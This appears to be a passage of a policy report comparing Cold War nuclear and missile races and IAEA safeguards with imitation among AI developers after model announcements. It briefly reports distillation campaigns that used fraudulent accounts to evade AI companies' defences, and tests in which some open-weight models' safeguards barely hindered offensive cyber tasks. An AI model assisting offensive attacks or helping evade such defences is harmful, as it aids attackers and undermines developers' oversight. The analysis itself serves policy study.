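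News of Fuchs's spying hurried the Americans further. Galison and Bernstein, in a 1989 history of the decision, describe how the fear that he had given away something vital helped push Truman into a secret order on 10 March 1950. The order endorsed preparations for producing a hydrogen bomb before scientists knew whether they could build one. In the same month, 68 per cent of Americans polled wanted to seek international control first, although more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos during the war, doubted that Fuchs had helped the Soviet hydrogen bomb at all, since there had been almost nothing useful to steal in 1946. The design that eventually worked dates from the spring of 1951, when Fuchs was in prison.

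In October 1949 Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, who sat on the committee advising the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that the United States invite other nations to pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought that "available physical means" would probably detect any test by a country that broke the pledge.

The physical evidence came mostly from fallout. An atomic explosion splits heavy nuclei into radioactive fragments, and if it happens in the open air, the wind carries some of them across borders. Aircraft can collect them on filter paper over the ocean. The fragments decay at different known rates, so chemists can estimate from their proportions when the explosion took place. Fusion also releases very fast neutrons, which create other isotopes that let chemists distinguish a thermonuclear test from an ordinary atomic one. The United States had discovered the Soviet test of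 1949 from fallout collected by aircraft, without anyone entering the Soviet Union.

A ban that relies on fallout permits theoretical work, which nobody can see from afar. It depends on the builders needing a full-scale test before they can trust the weapon, and on the test being too large to hide. (A developer like Larkfield can test its model without putting anything in the air.)

The idea came back in 1952. Secretary of State Dean Acheson had appointed a disarmament panel chaired by Oppenheimer. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list the other consultants present on 6 May, among them Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, and Allen Dulles of the CIA. Bundy was the panel's secretary. Acheson expected advice about the long term, but the panel tried to stop a test named Mike, which the Atomic Energy Commission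 had scheduled for 1 November.

Mike was built to find out whether a large thermonuclear reaction would work. It weighed about 80 tons and was not a usable weapon. The panel argued that if the test succeeded, the Soviet Union would also learn that such a reaction worked and would have an urgent reason to catch up. It wanted both countries to agree not to hold such tests, and to do so before the first one, because the chance would be gone afterwards.

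The panel also pointed out that Soviet scientists could collect Mike's fallout and learn something about its design. Fallout that exposed a banned test would therefore also reveal part of how the bomb worked. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union learned anything from Mike, but its equipment was probably not good enough. That is a problem for the panel's argument, because a mutual ban required the Soviet Union to be able to detect American tests too. Cruder evidence might have been enough, since it only had to show that a test had taken place, and Americans did a poor job of keeping Mike secret.

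The State Department's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), dated 10 September, says that the department would not want to appear to suppress any report by the panel. In October Acheson and the Secretary of Defense, Robert Lovett, dismissed the proposal at a meeting of the National Security Council, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it. Truman never saw the proposal. Mike exploded on schedule, and the government tried and failed to impose a news blackout. The National Security Council's *Psychological Exploitation of Certain Thermonuclear Developments* (1952) shows that on 12 November Lovett still objected to any announcement.

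Those who think the United States missed a chance rely heavily on the tests that followed. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that was partly thermonuclear. In March 1954 the United States tested a true hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry, and the Soviet Union tested its own twenty months later. Galison and Bernstein take this gap as confirmation that the United States was ahead, as Oppenheimer and Bush had believed in 1952. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, compared the tests on both sides and concluded that the Americans could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear test before acting and still caught up in time. If he was right, the United States could have offered a ban and watched for fallout from Soviet tests at little risk.

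York also guessed how American restraint from 1949 onwards would have affected the Soviet programme. He thought that without American tests to spur and inform it, the first Soviet superbomb would most probably have come in 1957 or 1958 instead of 1955. In the worst case he found plausible, it would still have come in 1955. This is one well-informed man's estimate, and it puts the effect of the American example at between zero and about three years.

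The case that Soviet work would have gone on regardless is at least as strong. The Soviet test of August 1953 came only nine months after Mike, hardly long enough to have developed a bomb in response. Bundy himself found no sign that Stalin or his scientists had ever hesitated. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, argued that the Soviet Union would use a ban to catch up and then break it, and that it would never accept inspectors if monitoring from afar stopped working. The Pentagon was concerned about the consequences of misjudging the Soviets, and a 1952 letter, since published by the State Department, warned that it would be "disastrous" if the Russians were first to have about a hundred deliverable hydrogen bombs.

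The 1953 test is good evidence that American restraint alone would not have stopped Soviet research, but much weaker evidence about a mutual ban, because nobody offered one. Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban. He thinks the American programme had too much support to stop by 1952, and that the winter of 1949–50 was a better moment. He was the panel's secretary, so he was not a neutral judge. The method of checking was sound, however. In 1963 the two countries banned tests in the atmosphere without inspectors, and Baker finds no known major failure in the network of about 300 stations that now monitors sound and air for signs of nuclear tests.

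### Rivals who were not there

The United States started its atomic bomb project because it feared a German bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about German uranium research, and in 1941 Roosevelt told Bush to make an atomic bomb a top priority. Bundy calls this "false fear" of something Hitler was not trying to do. German officials had looked into a bomb, but by mid-1942 they had decided against an industrial effort, and the Allies did not find out.

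In November 1944, an American mission named Alsos, which followed the armies across Europe to investigate German science, captured papers in Strasbourg that persuaded its scientific head that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Over the following months the mission got the German project's laboratories, its uranium and most of its physicists, which is more access than most inspectors have ever had. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. Almost everyone else stayed, and they tested their own bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. By then the project had enormous factories, and the Allies were still fighting Japan. The same news might have had more effect in 1942, before the factories existed, but the Allies had no way of getting it then.

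Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, led to a hasty imitation and a false alarm. The Soviet Union launched it on 4 October 1957. Two months later the United States tried to launch a small satellite on a Vanguard rocket that had never flown with all its stages live. The rocket rose about a metre and blew up in front of the press. An Army team succeeded on 31 January 1958, and was this quick because it had already built most of its rocket. The Soviet launch therefore changed how much risk Washington would accept more than what American engineers could do.

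The false alarm concerned missiles. The rocket that carried Sputnik could also carry a warhead to America, and Soviet leaders boasted that they were mass-producing such rockets. American intelligence agencies had spy planes, but these had photographed only a small part of the country, so the agencies had to estimate what Soviet factories could produce. In August 1960 an American satellite dropped its first capsule of film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the spy-plane flights of the previous four years. The agencies' joint estimates, since declassified, then fell:

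| Date of the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| The true number | 4 |

Another reason, besides the photographs, was that in 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the Soviet missile force was small.

John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the "missile gap", and in March 1961 he asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and a larger production line for Minuteman missiles. When the estimate of Soviet missiles was cut sharply in September, he did not withdraw the request or reduce the programme to match the smaller threat. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 656 missiles on its Polaris submarines. The new estimate helped the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, to refuse the Air Force, which wanted far more,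 but he reportedly settled on 1,000 Minutemen because he thought Congress would not accept fewer.

It may have mattered who saw the evidence. President Eisenhower, Kennedy's predecessor, had doubted the gap for years, partly because spy-plane photographs had shown so few missile sites, but he would not say so in public because the flights were secret. His critics in Congress and the press, who had not seen the photographs, therefore kept demanding missiles based on Soviet boasts and leaked estimates.

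In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, publicly announced that American forces were much stronger than Soviet ones, which showed Moscow that its bluff had failed. Many historians think the wish to make up for this exposed weakness was among Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year, although he also wanted to protect Cuba. Baliga and Sjöström's models would predict something like this from a weak country that could no longer hide its weakness. In the longer run, satellites helped arms control. Baker notes that some later arms limits had no inspectors, and that each side counted the other's missiles by satellite instead.

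### What so few cases can show

These four or five episodes aren't independent of each other. The same handful of governments appears in all of them, and often the same people. Bush urged Roosevelt on in 1941 and tried to hold Truman back in 1952. Truman's advisers had the recent Soviet bomb in mind when they decided about the hydrogen bomb, and the Americans who overestimated Soviet missiles in 1960 knew they had been surprised in 1949 and again by Sputnik.

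There is no control group either. To measure the Smyth Report's effect, one would need a second Soviet Union that had the spies and the news of Hiroshima but not the report. York tried to construct something like that comparison for the hydrogen bomb in his alternative history, which rests on his own judgement of how fast Soviet physicists would have worked. Even where the timing looks informative, two or three possible causes usually coincided. Satellite images and Penkovsky's reports arrived in the same months, and the Smyth Report came out six days after Hiroshima.

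The cases also include no inspection like the one Larkfield faces, in which a developer lets outsiders in after an event. Alsos inspected a defeated enemy, the satellites flew without anyone's permission, and the 1952 plan was meant to avoid inspectors. The cases are therefore a better guide to how governments react to news about a rival than to how they react to an inspector's report.

A single case can still refute a general rule. A race does not require a demonstrated capability, since Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, when nobody knew how to build one. Accurate information about a rival also does not always stop a race. Los Alamos kept working after documents found at Strasbourg showed that Germany had no atomic bomb, and the United States deployed Minuteman missiles after learning that it was not behind the Soviet Union. In both cases, the information came after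 the United States had committed money and built factories.

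## Imitation after AI announcements since 2024

AI companies announce new models on known dates and publish scores on many of the same tests, so anyone can count the days between one company's result and a rival's. It is harder to tell whether the first result caused the second or the rival was already working toward it.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and released a weaker version, o1-preview. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in AIME, an exam for America's best high-school mathematicians, compared with 12 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o.

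Rivals learned more from the announcement than that such a model was possible. OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. It also published charts showing that o1's score rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It withheld the algorithm, the training data and the model's raw reasoning, and showed users only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the reasoning, along with user experience and the wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation. General Groves had made roughly the same division between what to publish and what to withhold for the Smyth Report.

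On 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI announced o1-preview, the Hangzhou AI company DeepSeek responded with R1-Lite-Preview. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that the model matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests, and let users read its reasoning. The full R1 followed on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, as an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone could download its weights.

| Model | Date | Days after the announcement | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH (%) |
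|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 44.6 | 85.5 |
| o1, first figures | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 74.4 | 94.8 |
| R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 | 52.5 | 91.6 |
| o1, December version | 17 December 2024 | 96 | 79.2 | 96.4 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 79.8 | 97.3 |

These are all the companies' own figures. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that, by DeepSeek's account, R1-Lite-Preview came out ahead on only three of six reasoning tests. It beat the model OpenAI had released in September but scored well below the better one whose scores OpenAI had published the same day.

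R1 caught up with o1 in mathematics and nearly did so in competitive programming. But *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that it trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5 per cent against 75.7) and on factual recall (30.1 against 47.0). So the figure of 130 days applies only to matching the most impressive part of o1.

### What DeepSeek had to work out

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model that it had trained to predict text, and made it practise on problems with checkable answers. Its algorithm, called GRPO, works like this:

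1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward *r*, which is mainly 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each answer with the rest of the group by calculating *A* = (*r* − the group's mean) / (the group's standard deviation).
4. Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely, with a limit on how far the model can shift in one step.

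If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so right answers score about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already sometimes gets the right answer. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper, explains that V3-Base guessed well enough for this to work. It was already more accurate than GPT-4o on the reasoning problems.

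This kind of practice raised V3-Base's AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent without any worked examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 with extra training stages that included worked examples.

R1-Zero took about 198 hours to train on 512 chips, and R1 took about another 80, for a total of less than 12 of the 130 days. That excludes training the base model and DeepSeek's earlier trials on a smaller model. Still, a company with a strong base model and the right idea could do the last step in under two weeks, so OpenAI's secrecy could only protect it until rivals had both.

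### Would it have happened anyway?

DeepSeek's researchers published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. V3-Base's training data ends in July 2024. So DeepSeek had the algorithm, and was probably already preparing the base model, before the o1 announcement.

The main difficulty in measuring imitation is that the time a rival takes to match a capability doesn't show how much time the announcement saved it. Suppose a rival matches a new capability 130 days after the announcement. The announcement saved it 20 days if it would otherwise have needed 150 days, but 600 days if it would have needed two years.

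OpenAI's charts may still have influenced DeepSeek, because they showed that more of this kind of training kept improving results, which is useful to know before committing hundreds of chips. But the timing of R1 may have depended more on its base model, V3, than on o1, since DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December, only 25 days before R1. DeepSeek's internal plans and records of how it used its chips before and after 12 September would help settle this. DeepSeek has not published them, but an inspector could ask for them.

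Counting the rivals that released similar models at about the same time doesn't help much in distinguishing imitation from independent development. Alibaba's Qwen team also released a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in 2024. Close release dates could result either from companies working in parallel or from several imitators responding to the same announcement.

A better check is to compare R1's lag behind o1 with the usual lag. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put the general lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at four to eight months, and found that it had narrowed over the previous two years. R1's lag was a little over four months, which is at the fast end of that range and probably faster than normal for 2024. But R1 is the best-known imitator, and the fastest of many rivals will be faster than usual whatever the cause. So o1 may have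 sped DeepSeek up, but DeepSeek could have been this fast without copying anything.

There is better evidence that secrecy held back everyone else. DeepSeek published its method along with R1, and Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, says in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". This is one researcher's impression, and interest in reasoning models was growing anyway. But if she is roughly right, most researchers learned more from DeepSeek's published method than from OpenAI's announcement, which came four months earlier. OpenAI's secrecy would then have slowed the wider field more than it slowed DeepSeek, the rival that mattered most.

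### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation can get around a secret method because it needs only the other model's outputs. A model's raw reasoning is especially useful for this, so hiding it may protect a lead. At DeepSeek, Guo and colleagues trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1-style reasoning. Those models became strong reasoners without any reinforcement learning of their own. Realtid's *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*, a Swedish article based on The Economist, describes a similar experiment in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. If OpenAI had shown o1's reasoning, rivals could have tried training their own models on it.

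Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University collected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and trained one of Alibaba's models on them. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* describes the study, which Reuters found in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents. GSMinfo's *Китайские модели искусственного интеллекта обучаются на ответах ChatGPT* dates the study to November 2024, less than three months after o1 was announced.

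Whether DeepSeek did anything like this for R1 is disputed. In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected it had. DeepSeek told the referees who reviewed its paper for *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Sun found the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face and one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek's training method was good enough without those examples.

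Guo and colleagues concede that the web pages in V3-Base's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. None of those answers can have come from o1 after its release, because the data's July cut-off came earlier. But DeepSeek has not published the training data, so nobody outside the company can check either the denial or the accusation.

The accusations about later models are more detailed. In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI had detected new methods meant to evade its defences, and The News that it had linked some of the activity to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. Eleven days later the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from its Claude models. Anthropic's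 *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for reinforcement learning |

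Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. If these accounts are accurate, rivals valued hidden reasoning enough to put effort into rebuilding it.

Anthropic also detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is the most direct evidence of imitation in any of these cases, because a rival changed what it was doing immediately after a launch. But MiniMax could query the new model. Larkfield's rivals have no such access, so news of the forged payment orders would give them nothing to distil.

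Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for the export controls it supports. It says industry partners corroborated some of its attributions. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry called similar allegations from the US government groundless, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, partly supports this by pointing out that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. But those developers had permission, while Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and restricts the use of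 its outputs to train rivals. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the argument as one over where fraud ends and standard practice begins.

Distillation may explain much of how quickly rivals catch up. Realtid gives an estimate, without explaining its basis, that Chinese models are three to six months behind the best American ones and that the gap could be nearly twice as long without distillation. Chinese industry sources also credit better algorithms and model designs, according to Mediafax. Some of the catching up may be superficial. ASIS International reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in an April 2026 memo that distilled models can appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If he is right, dates taken from benchmark tables make rivals look closer than they are.

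Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected over 180 million messages from its models in five months, and says its countermeasures have since cut such collection by 90 to 99 per cent. If the cut lasts, which Anthropic doesn't take for granted, and Chinese models fall further behind, that would suggest distillation had mattered a lot. But the US government said in November that it would also tighten restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which could widen the gap by itself. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports both that decision and a July meeting at which Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no commitments.

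### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at cyberattacks, and offered it only to selected organisations. AISI tested it on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI published how far each model got, so an outside body supported the claim about the model's strength without Anthropic disclosing its training method.

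Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these ranges from end to end. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and AISI took this as a sign that the gains extended beyond one family of models. Both results came in the same month. Since large training runs alone take weeks or months, OpenAI can hardly have built GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos Preview. It might have launched the model earlier in response, but the capability must have come from parallel work. If GPT-5.5 had come out in August, the same result would have looked like imitation.

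Open-weight developers were further behind. In July 2026, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute found a closed model with a similar score for each open one and counted the months between their releases:

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
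| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

AISI's overall estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI trusts the results from the ranges less than those from the short tasks because there are fewer ranges. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

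Adding four to seven months to April suggests that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of calculation because its estimate is based on closed models released up to February and doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the larger jump that followed. Its caution seems justified so far. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in tests by AISI and its American counterpart but was still far behind the leading American models, and suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has reportedly warned that distillation can bring a company close to the frontier but not necessarily past it.

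Governments responded mainly by preparing for the capability to spread. AISI mentions international warnings about cyber risk, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their own defence. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that financial regulators were asking for more information about frontier models by June. It also cites an AISI official's estimate that open-weight models lag frontier models by five to seven months, which defenders can use as a deadline for repairs.

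It is much less clear that Mythos Preview changed what Chinese developers did. They released stronger models afterward, GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July, but they had been doing that before April too.

None of these cases clearly shows an imitation race either, though a few show possible signs of carelessness. Guo and colleagues rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and DeepSeek clarified some safety details only when referees asked, in a version of the paper published eight months after the model. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Kimi K3 helped with offensive work without refusing. But weak safeguards are common in open-weight models, and users can often remove them anyway. We can't attribute these weaknesses to haste without knowing how carefully DeepSeek or Moonshot tested their models when they were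 not trying to catch up with a competitor.

### Mathematics from an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, as The Next Web reported. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can therefore verify these proofs without learning how OpenAI trained the model. The check doesn't show how much help the model had or how many problems it failed to solve.

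OpenAI revealed less to rivals this time than it did with o1. Rivals can't query the model, and 722 finished manuscripts are poor material for distillation compared with the hundreds of thousands of worked examples DeepSeek used. If withholding the method and the model slows imitation, rivals should take longer to match these results than DeepSeek took to match o1. At DeepSeek's pace, a rival would partly match them on 14 December 2026 and fully match them on 13 February 2027, so the lack of even a partial match before mid-December would not show that secrecy had worked.

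## Nuclear safeguards and how failures changed them

The IAEA has inspected nuclear plants since the 1960s, so it has a much longer record than any AI inspector of protecting the secrets of the states it inspects, and of failing to detect what they hid. Its *safeguards* use declarations, accounting and inspections to check that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes them as the most frequently cited model for governing AI internationally, but expresses doubt that they fit this purpose.

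### From declaration to finding

A state starts by declaring what it has, sending the agency the design of each plant and regular accounts of the nuclear material inside. The central document is the physical inventory listing, which lists all of a plant's material by type, quantity, form and location (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

Declarations also have to come early enough to be useful. An older rule let states wait to submit a new plant's design information until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. The current rule requires the first design information as soon as a state decides to build. Iran stopped following the current rule in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

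Inspectors then check whether the books balance:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If the measured stock is 108 kg, someone may have diverted the missing 2 kg for use in a bomb, but it may also be stuck in the pipes or be a measurement error. Errors matter most in large plants that handle material as liquid or powder. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent is 80 kg.

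The IAEA's threshold for concern about missing nuclear material is the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The agency also sets how quickly inspectors should detect a loss, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to detect a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
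| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

An error of 80 kg is ten significant quantities of plutonium, so accounting alone can't rule out a diversion at the largest plants.

Where the material comes in separate items, inspectors count them all and measure a random sample. If a store holds *N* items, the state has falsified *r* of them and inspectors check *n*, the chance of catching at least one is

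P = 1 − C(*N* − *r*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each supposed to contain 1.6 kg of plutonium. A state that wants 8 kg has to empty five of them. If inspectors check 20 cans, the chance that all five empty ones are among the 80 they leave alone is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

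so they catch at least one with a probability of about 68 per cent. To reach 90 per cent they would have to check 37.

The method works because a bomb takes more material than one can holds. If one can were enough, inspectors who checked 20 cans out of 100 would have only a one in five chance of detecting the diversion, and they would have to check 90 to have a 90 per cent chance. A state could instead take 80 grams from every can. Inspectors could then detect the diversion by checking any can, but only with an instrument precise enough to measure a 5 per cent shortfall.

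Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again. The agency calls this *continuity of knowledge*, and it is hard to restore once lost. Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) says that, as a result, it can never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) Iran has made.

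To look for activities a state hasn't declared, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can identify particles too small to see. The traces last for years. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) describes samples from 2019 and 2020 that pointed to nuclear work Iran had abandoned in the early 2000s.

Most inspections are routine, although the agency may make some of them at random and without notice. A *special inspection* is the system's closest equivalent to a post-incident inspection. The agency can ask for one if it finds a state's information and explanations inadequate, and it can ask to see places the state never declared. States must also promptly report any unusual incident that may have caused a loss of material. But the agency has very little experience with special inspections. Romania invited one in 1992, after its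 dictatorship fell, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

Alvira (2026) explains in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that inspectors only make a technical assessment, which the director general reports, and the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, votes on whether a state has broken its agreement. Neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements define non-compliance. The Board may also find that the agency lacks the evidence to verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. Alvira warns that people mistake a finding of non-compliance for proof of a secret weapons programme.

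### Keeping the host's secrets

In the 1960s, West German and Japanese companies feared that inspectors would steal their trade secrets. INFCIRC/153, the model agreement that the IAEA drew up for NPT members in 1971, obliges the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except its Board and the staff who need it for their work. It needs a Board decision and the consent of the states concerned to publish even summary figures.

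Other clauses limit what inspectors can see or take away. Inspectors can read especially sensitive designs on the host's premises and leave the papers there. A host can ask the agency to measure only what goes into and comes out of a secret step in a process. The host can also reject individual inspectors.

Gas centrifuges were a harder case. Their design is a commercial secret and could also help another state make bomb material, so the owners wanted to keep inspectors well away. But from outside the hall, inspectors could not rule out that a plant for reactor fuel was enriching uranium further. In the early 1980s the owners and the agency agreed that inspectors could enter the hall a few times a year, within two hours of asking, and look for changes to the pipework that would suggest higher enrichment. This is almost inspection without disclosure in the sense used here, because the inspectors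 answer an agreed question without seeing inside the machines or learning how they work.

The Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, extends this idea to *managed access*. A host may shield sensitive items, for example by covering equipment or switching off screens, but must still let inspectors do whatever they need to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. At Larkfield, managed access might let inspectors read the logs of the forgery tests but not the training code. That would be enough only if the cause lay outside the training.

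The IAEA publishes little about individual states. In September 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, declined to release an inspection agreement he had just signed with Iran, explaining that such documents are not public (IAEA, 2025). The agency's report on Iran of 4 June 2026 was for official use only until the Board released it six days later. Journalists had seen the following November's report by the date it carried, as Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) shows. The Iranian news site Tabnak published what it presented as the full text in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Even if inspectors keep quiet, a report that goes to dozens of governments is likely to leak, so an AI developer would need to worry about what goes into the report as well as what the inspectors see.

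Some of the IAEA's best leads come from national intelligence services. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Carnegie and Carson argue that a government that discovers a violation may say nothing, because sharing the evidence could expose the satellite or spy that supplied it. An international agency can help if it can check the tip and act on it without passing it on. The IAEA became better at this in the early 1990s. Carnegie and Carson collected data on the intelligence that states gave the agency, and found that states shared more after the change and that there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

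This is some of the best evidence that a discreet inspectorate can restrain states that want a dangerous technology. But it is only a before-and-after comparison, and the Cold War ended in the same years. Carnegie and Carson also warn that governments with good spies gain influence over whom the agency investigates.

### Iraq, North Korea and Syria

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre about twice a year without finding anything seriously wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had been done in other buildings at the site they had been visiting. Iraq had also started a plan to take declared reactor fuel and make a bomb from it before inspectors could notice the fuel was missing.

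The accounts had been a poor guide because they covered only what Iraq had declared. The IAEA now distinguishes between checking that a declaration is *correct* and checking that it is *complete*. Baker and colleagues start from the same distinction in their framework for AI. In 1992 the Board confirmed that special inspections could include undeclared places. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997. States that accept it must also declare things like research without nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but Iran has not.

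North Korea was an early test of the stronger approach. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. The agency's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium in several different years. American satellite photographs showed what looked like two disguised waste stores, whose contents might have shown whether the declaration was true. The agency asked for a special inspection of both in February 1993, and the Board, which had seen the photographs in a closed session, backed the request. North Korea said the sites were military and refused. In March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

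*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the North Korean case among the successes of safeguards, because inspectors spotted the discrepancy and North Korea faced sanctions. Safeguards did succeed at detection, but the agency never carried out the special inspection, so it knew that the declaration was wrong but not by how much. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June 1993, and in 1994 it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about its past operation. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

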